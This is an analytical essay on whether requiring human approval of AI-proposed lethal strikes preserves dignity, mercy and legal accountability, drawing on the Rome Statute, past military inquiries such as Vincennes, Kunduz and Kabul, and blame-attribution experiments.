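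Heyns had conceded part of this in 2013, when he wrote that robots would not typically act out of revenge or panic, and do not rape. Renic and Schwarz accept that people constantly fall short of moral standards in war, but object that an autonomous weapon lacks the capacity to meet them. That answer is fair only if people sometimes spare those they could lawfully kill. They surely do, but nobody knows how often, because refusals leave little trace.

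An approver who hates the enemy doesn't give the colonel any real consideration either. But she can only refuse strikes, so her hatred does not add to his danger.

### Approval after a few seconds

Suppose the approver has eight seconds. Her screen shows a man on foot, in a box labelled "combatant". The outline looks right, so she approves the strike. Some Israeli officers have described reviews not much longer than this, saying they spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by Lavender.

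At most she has considered whether the label was plausible, and she has not considered the man himself. Asaro foresaw this case, writing that someone who must rush through a list of targets, without the time or information to judge them, "may be no better than an automaton". He therefore treats a human decision-maker as necessary but not sufficient. That person must also have training, information and time to deliberate, and must be accountable for the decision. He also anticipated the excuse that a machine would do no worse than she does. He argues that an army that has reduced its operators to the level of a machine has not shown that this level is acceptable.

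A targeted man's chance of mercy depends on what the human approver can see and what her orders allow. If he throws down his rifle and raises his hands, the law forbids the strike, and an ordinary approval rule lets her refuse it. But if he is a frightened conscript fetching water, the law allows her to kill him, and she can spare him only if her commanders let her refuse lawful strikes out of pity. They have a serious reason not to, because he may shoot one of their soldiers the next day. If she is allowed to check only whether the target is lawful, he has nobody to appeal to, even though a human being is watching him.

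The approver may regret pressing the button for years without having exercised any judgement beforehand, so conscience is harder to satisfy than it may seem. If she never thought about what she was doing, she carries the weight of a decision she hardly made.

Even a careful approver may consider only some of the people she kills. If the proposal names only the colonel but the strike also kills his driver and two guards, she may have read a long file on him and seen the others only as a number in an estimate.

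Renic and Schwarz show that human involvement does little to guarantee the dignity of those killed. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 named three processes that weaken moral restraint in mass violence. *Authorization* lets people feel that someone above them has already settled whether the killing is right. *Routinization* breaks the work into small procedures, so that people attend to the details rather than the meaning of the whole. *Dehumanization* removes the victims from moral concern, and Kelman thought it eventually diminished the killers as well.

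People took part at every stage in the cases that Renic and Schwarz use. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which encouraged soldiers to kill anyone who might be an enemy. Wayne Smith, a medic, said the body count had wrecked the soldiers' values. In the later American drone programme, an intelligence source said analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector", long before anyone asked whether it was right to kill him. Barack Obama recalled having to remind those involved that "this isn't target practice".

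Renic and Schwarz argue against autonomous weapons, but these cases count equally against nominal approval. An operator who answers forty prompts in a shift works under all of Kelman's conditions. Her commanders have authorised the system, the prompts have made killing routine, and her screen shows people as boxes.

The cases are limited as evidence. Renic and Schwarz chose them to illustrate a pattern, and they deny that autonomous weapons are the moral equivalent of genocide. They also acknowledge that the dehumanisation in the drone programme came mainly from policy, and that many accounts of drone strikes describe intimacy and psychological strain. Some crews watched a man for days and found it hard to kill him. So routine doesn't always destroy consideration for the target, and time spent observing a person may help to preserve it.

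### Losing the habit

An army might give its approvers more time, but they would still need the moral judgement to use it well. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), fears that they will lose that judgement through lack of practice, which is known as *moral deskilling*. The idea of deskilling comes from Harry Braverman, who wrote in the 1970s about factory workers whose crafts machines had taken over. The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended it to soldiers. Following Aristotle, she holds that people acquire virtues by exercising them. A soldier learns restraint by repeatedly noticing what is morally important in a situation and acting on it. If software gives him finished answers, he gets less practice, and the recruits who follow him start from a lower standard.

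Guha and Galliott call Vallor's prediction speculative, and Nigel Biggar thinks that soldiers who work with AI will be "differently skilled", not less skilled. Güneysu answers that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work such as nursing. He infers that the same is bound to happen in armies, but concedes that most of the evidence comes from outside the military. He thinks early signs are visible in Gaza, where Israeli soldiers mocked dead and bereaved civilians, but says that further research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanisation there is due to AI. Hatred, distance and decades of occupation could explain it without AI.

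Moral deskilling is therefore a plausible danger, but nobody has yet demonstrated it in an army. It would be worth testing, because an approver who deliberates seriously in her first week might simply be clicking by her fortieth, even though the rule has not changed and she still signs off on every strike. The rule could also have the opposite effect. If she regularly has to form her own view of the person targeted and can act on it, approving strikes gives her the practice that Vallor thinks soldiers need.

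All three versions support deliberation about a particular person, by someone who can see enough of him to think about him and who is free to refuse. A bare requirement of consent does not meet that standard. *The Ethical and Legal Case Against Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) similarly observes that some of the moral arguments for banning these weapons also justify especially restrictive readings of "meaningful human control". A government that cites dignity in favour of an approval rule but allows eight seconds per target does not provide the deliberation its argument requires. It puts its approvers at risk of blame without benefiting the people they kill.

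### If approval never changed an outcome

Suppose an approver thinks carefully about 200 lawful targets over a year and approves every one. The same people die as if the software had acted alone. Someone who judges weapons only by their results will see no benefit in the human review, and argument is unlikely to change their mind. Conversely, Heller thinks there is no way to rebut people who believe a machine's killing is wrong whatever the consequences, because one either accepts their premises or doesn't.

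But an approval rule doesn't force as sharp a choice between dignity and civilian lives as a ban does. Heller challenges opponents of autonomous weapons with the possibility that machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and notes that even Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic, admits that this would be a strong reason to deploy them. An army with an approval rule can keep the accurate machine and add a person whose only power is to refuse a strike. That protects dignity, though it causes some delay and prevents some lawful strikes. It need not lead to more civilian deaths, provided that the army doesn't accept worse software because the approver is there.

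A criminal trial helps to show what the benefit might be. Most people think a man is entitled to a fair trial even when the evidence is so overwhelming that a summary judgement would also convict him. In the same way, the approver's 200 decisions could give each victim the consideration that Heyns and Asaro thought he deserved, even though it saved none of them. On this view the benefit is real, but it is much less than a trial provides. A defendant hears the charge and can answer it, and the public can watch, whereas a man targeted by a drone takes no part in the decision and will never learn of it.

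An approver can also exercise her conscience without changing the result, because she judges each killing and accepts it as her own act. It is harder to believe that approvers can show mercy if they approve every proposal. One approver might go a year without wanting to spare anyone. But if a whole army's approvers handle thousands of lawful proposals and never spare a person out of pity, they probably weren't free to do so.

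## Whether approval leaves someone answerable in law

Supporters of approval rules often argue that an approver gives investigators someone to question and, if necessary, punish. That benefit would remain even if the approver never caught an error or spared anyone.

Suppose the drone operator from the first section approves the strike on the pickup truck, and the missile kills a farmer and his two sons. A prosecutor might ask whether she committed a crime, and her superiors whether she was careless enough to deserve military discipline. The farmer's government might hold the operator's government responsible and demand compensation, and his widow might want someone to explain why they died. Criminal guilt, discipline, state responsibility and the duty to explain have different standards, and having a human approver matters much more to some than to others.

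Boulanin and Bo (2023) point out in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* that states already agree that machines cannot be held accountable for violations of international humanitarian law. States disagree about which people can be held accountable, and for what.

### An honest mistake

The most obvious charge against the operator is the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains how such a charge would work. The report is about autonomous weapons, but a prosecutor would have to prove the same crime against an approver.

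The prosecutor must prove an act and a state of mind. The act is easy to prove because the approver consented to the strike and the people in the truck were civilians. Under the Rome Statute, the crime is directing the attack, so no one needs to have died.

The required state of mind is much harder to establish. Article 30 of the Statute generally requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events", and she knows a fact if she is aware of it. The operator meant to destroy the truck, but she thought it was carrying fighters, so she neither meant to attack civilians nor knew she was doing so.

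Lawyers call this a mistake of fact, and it can defeat the charge even if she was careless. Heller gives the example of a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral because he mistakes them for Taliban fighters. In Heller's view, the operator could not be convicted of a war crime even if his mistake was grossly negligent. So proving that our operator should have looked harder would not be enough to convict her of this crime, because it would prove only negligence.

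International humanitarian law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including checking that the target is military. But Bo and colleagues note that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. A prosecutor could offer the failure as evidence that the approver meant to hit civilians. A one-minute look at a grainy picture is poor evidence of that, especially if her orders allowed one minute. The less she could see, the easier it is to believe that she trusted the label marking the target as military.

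### When she had reason to doubt

Suppose her instructors had told her that the program gets one in ten identifications wrong. She would have known there was a one-in-ten chance that the truck was civilian, but she still wouldn't have known that it was. If she didn't want to kill civilians, the prosecutor would need to show she was practically certain that she would kill them.

If she approves 50 proposals in a shift, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is over 99 per cent, so she could be practically certain of approving a wrong one. But the charge concerns the strike on the farmer's truck. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. On that view, her near-certainty about the shift does not make her guilty of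 this strike.

A prosecutor might instead argue that she was reckless, meaning that she foresaw the risk and took it without justification. Whether recklessness is enough depends on which law the court applies. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, covers cases where someone "wilfully" attacks civilians and causes death or injury. In the ICRC's commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and international tribunals have said the same about attacks on civilians. Article 30 of the Rome Statute doesn't mention recklessness, and many scholars conclude that the article generally excludes it.

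Some lawyers think the Statute might still cover a related idea from continental European law, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees that harm is likely and reconciles herself to it. Bo and colleagues, citing a 2021 article by Bo, say that reading would cover a user who accepted a high probability of an unlawful attack. One in ten is hardly a high probability. The operator could also reply that her superiors had tested the program and approved it for use. Bo and her colleagues think users are entitled to assume that a weapon's developers and testers acted in good faith.

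Suppose that a soldier near the road had messaged her that the truck belonged to a farmer. If she believed him and approved the strike anyway, she knowingly attacked a civilian and is guilty under either treaty. If she thought he was probably right but didn't want to spend time checking, she was at least reckless, and the dispute about the Rome Statute matters a great deal. If she never opened the message, she may have been only negligent.

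Earlier failures can also serve as warnings. Heller argues that someone who keeps using an autonomous weapon after it has acted unpredictably, especially in breach of IHL, could hardly plead ignorance. An approver who learned on Monday that the program had mislabelled three farm trucks would find it harder to claim on Tuesday that she had no doubts about a fourth.

Finally, suppose her commander demanded 400 decisions a shift, knew that a tenth of the proposals were wrong, and told approvers to stop questioning the labels. He seems more to blame than she does. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander criminally responsible for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires.

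But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime for her commander to prevent or punish, so he is not liable under Article 28.

The prosecutor could charge the commander with a crime of his own, such as ordering an attack on civilians, but would have to prove the necessary intent. In a shift of 400 approvals, the commander could expect about 40 wrongful strikes if his approvers caught nothing. That makes him harder to excuse than the operator, who was deciding about one truck. But commanders in any long bombing campaign know that some of their attacks will hit the wrong people, so a court would have to explain why this commander's knowledge was criminal when theirs was not.

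The operator's ignorance therefore makes it unfair to blame her and hard to convict her, and it can make her commander harder to convict too. The approval rule then identifies someone who approved the attack but is not guilty of a crime. An approver can be the "accountability attractor" that some scholars want only if she knows enough to recognise when an attack the software recommends would be a crime.

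In that case approval has a legal advantage over supervision. If she sees children climb into the truck and then presses "approve", she has plainly acted, whereas a supervisor who sees them and doesn't press "stop" has only failed to act. Bo and colleagues report that lawyers dispute whether failing to halt an unlawful attack counts as committing a war crime, and that the states negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. An approval rule avoids that dispute, but only for approvers who knew what they were approving.

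### Discipline and state responsibility

Militaries can discipline carelessness that falls short of a war crime. American military law, for example, defines simple negligence as failing to take the care that a reasonably careful person would take in similar circumstances. A reprimand might be fair if the operator skipped a required check of a second camera, but she has a good defence if she did everything her orders required in the minute they allowed.

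In some states, negligence can be enough for criminal liability for certain war crimes, while others handle negligence through administrative or disciplinary procedures. In some, including the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing might also apply, although soldiers are immune from domestic prosecution for acts of war that complied with international humanitarian law.

Even negligence can be hard to establish. Bo and colleagues warn that automation bias, complicated interfaces and opaque software may keep users from noticing a risk. A disciplinary board would have to ask whether a careful operator with the same training and screen would have noticed it. If the board instead compares the approver with someone who had an hour and a clear picture, it will punish her for conditions her superiors created.

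State responsibility doesn't require a guilty individual. A soldier acts for her state, so a strike counts as the state's conduct whether she approved it, a supervisor let it happen or a commander switched the drone on. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that the state always remains responsible for an autonomous weapon's effects, because a commander must authorise its deployment in accordance with international humanitarian law. If that is right, a state can be responsible without an approver. The state also can't discharge its own responsibility by convicting the approver, because individual and state responsibility operate concurrently, as *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* observes.

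The farmer's government would still have to show that the strike broke the law, and states disagree about how the law treats accidents. Bo and colleagues quote the American position that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland says that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm even when a weapon malfunctions. Some experts would ask whether the person deciding did what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available.

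States also have duties before and after an attack. They must train their forces in IHL, provide legal advisers and investigate suspected war crimes. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons for legality. A complaint against the state can therefore cover the program, the training and the pace of work. The one-minute limit that helps excuse the operator could also count against her government.

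These complaints are rare when they concern only poor training or a missing legal review. The complaining state must usually show that it has suffered an injury, and governments seldom publish enough about their procedures for another state to prove a failure. If the farmer's government had invited the foreign forces in, it might prefer not to complain. His widow could not bring an interstate claim herself, but she might receive a payment, since some armies assess the damage after every strike and sometimes offer money without admitting fault.

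### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. If programmers and commanders can neither predict nor control which targets a machine chooses, it seems unfair to blame them for its choices, and punishing the machine would be pointless. In a passage that Heller quotes, Sparrow wrote that using such weapons would be unethical "unless someone can be held responsible for the decisions they make".

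In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch predicted legal gaps in both the direct responsibility of the people who make or use an autonomous weapon and the responsibility of commanders. It also feared that the people involved would blame one another, leaving prosecutors unable to prove who gave the order, even when someone had deliberately used the weapon to commit a crime.

Heller thinks the critics exaggerate. Someone who programs a drone to kill civilians will probably leave a trace in its software or orders. When many people are involved, a court needs to find only one with the required state of mind. A prosecutor pursuing a commander may not need the name of the subordinate who committed the crime. In the case of Naser Orić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it is enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit or group under the superior's control. *Accountability*,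 a chapter in a book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, also rejects the claim that autonomy creates an accountability gap.

One of Heller's examples is doubtful. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about the flaw, but the programmer did, and Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. Aiding normally requires someone else to have committed the crime, and the officer had no guilty mind. Bo and colleagues add that under the Rome Statute a person who aids a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A programmer who kept quiet about the flaw, perhaps to meet a deadline, did not act for that purpose.

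Heller concedes that a gap remains when a weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody foresaw. No crime has then been committed, so no commander can be held responsible for failing to prevent one. But the same gap exists when human soldiers kill civilians by honest mistake. He therefore thinks the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they make such mistakes more often than soldiers do.

That is a fair answer to a critic who wants to ban the weapons, but it also undermines a common argument for human approval. The operator who approved the strike on the farmer also made an honest mistake. Nobody is guilty, because she believed the software, and nobody would have been guilty without an approver either, because nobody foresaw what the software would do.

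Legal responsibility gaps are also more common than moral ones. A commander who makes his approvers rush may deserve severe blame for the farmer's death even if no court could convict him of a war crime. Sparrow's argument applies only if blaming him would be unfair, and it would be fair because he told his approvers to stop questioning the labels.

### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Two reported incidents in Ukraine involved no approver. The first took place near Bakhmut in about 2024 but became public only in June 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said ten drones had used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers while cut off from their communications link. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that at least two combatants died. Kokhanovskyy is the main source for the account,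 and two months after it became public, experts still knew of no confirmed case of this kind.

If his account is true, there may have been no crime, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Kokhanovskyy also said of the attack area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". That knowledge could make the person who launches the drones easier to convict than the operator who approved the strike on the truck. A person who launched them knowing that a family lived in the area would also know that the family would die, and could not claim to have mistaken them for soldiers. His only defence would be that he had not known they were there.

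In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but that it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. The wreckage contained cameras and a commercial Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator, so Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself.

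Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, given that the operators had "selected a target category, not a victim". Requiring an approver might not have changed the answer. If a Russian officer had studied a photograph of the tanks and approved the attack before launch, the drone could still have hit the building, and the officer would not have intended that either. A pilot with a live video link might have steered the drone around the building, but an approval rule doesn't necessarily require such a pilot.

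A prosecutor might do better to ask whether the propane tanks were a lawful target. The Rome Statute also makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilian objects, even if the attack fails. If the people who programmed the drone knew that the tanks had no military use, they could be guilty of that crime wherever the drone exploded.

For deaths that nobody intended, Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that places enforceable duties on states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. He worries most about drones that lose contact after launch, because people can then be liable only for what they did beforehand. His proposal addresses honest mistakes more directly than an approval rule does, since a state or company could owe compensation even if nobody meant to kill civilians.

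Responsibility would be even harder to assign for a weapon that keeps learning in use, which neither incident involved. Homeland Security News Wire describes a hypothetical one that misidentifies a civilian vehicle after adapting to new battlefield data. The commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained it and the authority that certified it could each say that the weapon had changed since they dealt with it.

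### A record and a witness

Someone can owe an explanation without being guilty of anything. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* starts from the assumption that whenever a weapon kills someone, people are entitled to make another person answer for it. An approver can give part of the explanation, namely what she saw and why she said yes, to the farmer's widow or to an investigator acting for the widow.

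The approver probably can't explain why the software picked the truck. Users of a machine-learning system can see its inputs and outputs, but not necessarily how it got from one to the other. If she knew only that the screen showed "enemy vehicle", her explanation would be short and not very satisfying, but investigators would still learn from it that nobody had checked the label against anything else.

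Approval also creates a record if the army logs it. A log with only the time and the approver's "yes" proves only that she consented. To judge whether she had real control, an investigator would need to know what her screen showed, what intelligence it was based on, how long she looked at it, and how often she and her colleagues had refused approval. The investigator would also need to know what error rate her commanders had been told about and what pace they had set for approvals.

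An autonomous weapon can also keep logs, and Bo and colleagues suggest that these might make some investigations easier. So the approver's main contribution to an investigation is probably her testimony. She may remember that the video froze, that other operators had complained about the labels, or that her commander had shouted at someone for refusing a strike. None of this will be in the logs unless somebody wrote it down. But if she expects to take the blame, she has good reason to keep quiet, and a promise not to punish her for honest answers might produce a better inquiry than a threat of prosecution.

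Her testimony is useful only if investigators follow it up. Administrative inquiries, which many armed forces use to establish the facts, can look for systemic failures as well as individual misconduct. Critics cited by Bo and her colleagues complain that internal military investigations often have poor recordings, favour military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident in isolation. An investigator who works that way may stop once he learns that the operator said yes. If he asks why she believed the label, he will have to talk to the people who tested the program and the commander who gave her a minute to decide.

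Outsiders may never be able to question the person who approved a strike. States rarely publish the details of their investigations, and external investigators usually depend on states to share evidence. If a Russian officer had approved the attack in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators would still have had to work from the wreckage, unless Russia let them question him.

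## Who has been blamed when approved strikes went wrong

Critics of approval rules expect the approver to be blamed when an approved strike kills the wrong people. Devitt (2023) argues that society will probably punish operators because it wants somebody to be accountable, while those who create and maintain the decision systems answer for little. She calls such operators "cooked apples", meaning competent people whose own armed forces have put them in a position where they cannot judge properly, rather than people who have killed civilians deliberately or broken down under the strain of war.

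The claim that approvers become scapegoats is about how armed forces and the public behave, so past strikes can test it. Only cases in which an approver was scapegoated support it. An approver who had real control and failed to use it deserved some blame. If nobody was punished, the critics may still have a complaint, but it isn't about scapegoating.

### Five inquiries

The table covers five well-known incidents with finished official inquiries and one from the 2026 Iran war that has no published findings. The two Patriot shootdowns share a row.

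| Case | Automation in identifying the target | What the approver knew and could do | Who was named, and the sanction | Who else answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988: airliner, 290 dead | Yes, a combat system tracked the aircraft | Captain had under four minutes and wrong reports from his crew; could hold fire | Captain and crew; no punishment | Investigators asked for better displays; the US paid families in 1996 without admitting liability |
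| Patriot, 2003: two friendly aircraft, 3 dead | Yes, the system misidentified both | Crews relied on the system's own false reports; could hold fire or abort | Crews, by role; no known punishment | Reviewers criticised design, training and firing rules |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015: 42 dead | No AI; a gunship's targeting equipment played a part | Ground commander could not see the building; could withhold clearance | 16 people, including a general, names withheld; reprimands and other administrative penalties | The US president apologised; the US paid families |
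| Kabul drone strike, 2021: 10 dead | None reported | Strike team had watched the car for about eight hours; could wait | Nobody; no punishment | The Pentagon apologised and offered payments |
| World Central Kitchen convoy, 2024: 7 dead | None reported | Officers believed gunmen were aboard; could refuse | Two brigade officers dismissed; three senior commanders reprimanded | Israel's military admitted a grave mistake |
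| Minab school, 2026: at least 175 dead | None established | Not public | Nobody publicly | No official findings published |

The captain of the *Vincennes*, Will Rogers, had full authority to refuse to fire on the Iranian airliner. The ship's data showed the plane climbing, but crew members told him it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, decided that he had acted reasonably given what they told him. The Pentagon dropped a proposed letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, and Rogers later received a medal for his period in command.

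If anything, the investigators may have been too lenient with the captain. His cruiser had entered Iranian waters while chasing gunboats, which is relevant to why he was in such a hurry, and the Pentagon did not disclose this at the time. The case is also the opposite of Elish's crumple zone, because the people made the error even though the machine had the right information.

The Patriot shootdowns fit her pattern much better because the system twice reported a threat that did not exist and its operators believed it. The operators were obvious candidates for blame, but none is known to have been punished. A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado listed the missile's classification criteria, the firing rules and the crew's training among the causes, along with a fault in the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The Defense Science Board, which advises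 the Pentagon, later criticised how automatically the system operated. So in the one case where automation plainly misled the operators, reviewers examined the design closely. This may have been easier because the victims were allied and American airmen, whose services wanted to know what had happened.

A US gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew had taken off in a hurry without receiving the list of protected sites, and the aircraft's video link had then failed. After the gunship moved away to avoid a possible missile, its targeting equipment placed the intended building's coordinates in an empty field, so the crew looked for something nearby that matched a spoken description and chose the hospital. When the gunship came closer again, the equipment pointed to the right building, but the crew kept to their choice. Staff at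 headquarters had the hospital's coordinates on a list but did not match them to what the crew had reported.

The ground commander who cleared the attack could see none of this, but he could have waited until someone confirmed it was the right building. US Central Command disciplined 16 people, from the aircrew up to a general. The penalties were all administrative, and MSF said they were out of proportion to the 42 deaths. Some of the 16 may have received more than their share of the blame. Outsiders can't check, because the military did not publish its reasons for each person. But it is hard to call this scapegoating, because the investigators traced the failure through the aircraft, the ground force and headquarters.

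The approver in Kabul was in a far better position than the one in Kunduz, because the strike team had time, a clear enough picture and the authority to hold off. During the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the US team followed an aid worker's white Toyota for most of a day, convinced that he was preparing a bombing, and then killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch. He described the strike as an honest mistake made worse by confirmation bias, and left discipline to commanders, who recommended none. These approvers were not unfairly blamed, and some people would say they were treated too leniently.

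Israel responded quickly and more severely to its strikes on the World Central Kitchen convoy. The charity had agreed its route with the military, but the details had not reached the drone team, and officers mistook a bag for a gun. The team hit three vehicles one after another, following survivors from each to the next. Within four days, the military had concluded that the strikes broke its rules. It had also dismissed two brigade officers, a major and a colonel, and reprimanded three commanders above them, up to the head of Southern Command.

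Elish expected operators to be blamed in the first days after a publicised accident, and the officers here were blamed that quickly. Their conduct fits the pattern less well. By the military's own account, they attacked on weak evidence and then attacked again with even less reason, so the dismissals look deserved. The inquiry may still not have gone far enough, because it did not publicly examine whether months of permissive targeting had led those officers to expect that nobody would object.

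### The unfinished inquiry into Minab

The attack on the Minab school, on the first day of the Iran war, killed more people than any of the other incidents except the shooting down of the Iranian airliner. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two US officials who said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* adds that officers at US Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence.

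An approver who did not know that an entry on the target list was years old would resemble the drone operator who trusts a label. She would see a military site, check that it was a lawful target and approve it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources later told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify the intelligence. If so, much of the fault lies with whoever chose to skip that check, and punishing only the person who approved the final list would be close to a textbook case of scapegoating.

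The opposite has happened so far. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the reported findings pointed to a breach of the laws of war, not an innocent error, and called for accountability. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters that a US commander told lawmakers in May that the investigation was nearly finished, but was complex because the school stood on an active missile base. The Pentagon had assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since.

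The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the result in July as an "accountability vacuum". In late June, when asked about the strike, President Trump said he hadn't read the Pentagon's report and had seen nothing to convince him that the United States was responsible. As far as is publicly known, the findings have not been published since, and nobody has been sanctioned. It is too early to count the case either way, but having nobody held accountable may be worse for the families than having a scapegoat, because a trial or reprimand would have put at least some facts on record.

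### What the record supports

None of the five finished cases clearly involved scapegoating. Three of them (the *Vincennes*, the Patriots and Kabul) ended with no known punishment. In the other two, Kunduz and the convoy, the people punished seem to have deserved at least some of their punishment, and their commanders were punished too.

These five cases give little support to the claim that armed forces routinely scapegoat the people who approve strikes, but they are too few to refute it. If scapegoating followed 45 per cent of such incidents, a random sample of five would still contain no scapegoat about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So even if these cases were a random sample, they would not rule out a high rate.

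These cases are far from an ideal sample. All of them are famous and come from the United States or Israel, which publish at least some of their findings. Investigators are probably more likely to look beyond the operator when a case is famous, as they did after the Patriots hit allied aircraft. There would be no public record of a lieutenant reprimanded over a strike that no newspaper noticed, or of a sergeant whose commanders quietly stopped promoting him. But the sample also leaves out every wrongful strike that nobody investigated, and nobody was punished for those. The armed forces also investigated themselves, which gave them a motive to protect their reputation, either by blaming one junior officer or by finding that nobody did anything wrong. In these cases they more often did the latter.

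A case outside the table comes closer to scapegoating. In April 1994, two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots had misidentified the helicopters by eye, the electronic identification had failed, and the Air Force and Army had coordinated their flights badly. Only Captain Jim Wang faced a court martial. He supervised the controllers on a nearby radar aircraft and had neither fired at anything nor approved the attack. The court acquitted him in 1995, and his defenders have called him a scapegoat ever since. That label is debatable, because investigators also examined the others and the Air Force later penalised some of them. Still, critics have in mind this kind of case, in which one person is prosecuted for a widely shared failure.

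The five cases provide even less evidence about automation. Machines helped to identify the target in only two of them, and misled people in one. Both involved air defence, with minutes or less to decide, and both happened more than twenty years ago. None of the five resembles the situation of an analyst who approves names from a list compiled by a program. The nearest equivalent is Lavender in Gaza, and no public record has emerged of Israel punishing an officer for approving a target that Lavender had marked. The lack of such a record is consistent with careful approvals, but also with a failure to investigate them.

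In one civilian case, prosecutors brought criminal charges against the human operator but not the company. The Uber safety driver mentioned earlier pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame because she had been watching her phone instead of the road, but the company did too because its software failed.

### How people assign blame in experiments

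Because there are so few real cases, psychologists have studied how people assign blame in hypothetical ones. The study closest to the approver's position is about cars. Awad, Levine and their co-authors (2020) described crashes that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of the car, one driving and the other monitoring. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

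When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed the one that made it, and whether that was the human or the machine made little difference. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points to the blame. In other stories, the driver in charge was heading for the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing, so both were at fault. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine. These stories are somewhat like cases in which software proposes a wrongful strike and an approver accepts it.

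The size of the gap varied a great deal:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3 (choice between killing one pedestrian and five) | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

In the largest study, the human received less than three points more blame, a difference that would barely be noticeable in a courtroom. People seem to blame the human more, but the first two studies are not enough to conclude that the difference is large.

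A second result from the same experiments matters more for approval rules. In the second study, a fully automated car that killed a pedestrian scored 75.6 for blame and causal responsibility, averaged over ratings of the car and its manufacturer. When the same car made the same mistake and a human monitor also failed to act, the score fell about 16 points, to 59.5. This is roughly what Green fears when he says that oversight lets institutions shift blame. Awad, Levine and their co-authors worried that juries would therefore under-react to faulty software, and suggested that regulators might have to set safety standards for these cars instead of leaving the matter to the courts.

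Unlike the drivers in these stories, who could presumably have seen the pedestrian, an approver with a grainy picture could not have seen the farmer's children. People might excuse her if they knew that, and two studies of how people blame soldiers suggest they would make at least some allowance. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments in which a representative sample of Americans read about mistakes that killed civilians. The more autonomy the machine had, the less they blamed the drone operator. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that participants blamed soldiers who did the harm themselves more than soldiers who had handed their duties to a robot. Blame moved to others as soldiers became less involved in the harm, or when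 they didn't know about the programming that led to it.

Judging by these answers, people consider how much control an operator had when they assign blame. But the same results imply that an approval rule exposes her to more blame, because it puts her back into the decision. Whether that is fair depends on whether the rule also gives her real control, and the public may not be able to tell. A news report that an officer "approved the strike" sounds like full involvement even if she had eight seconds to decide.

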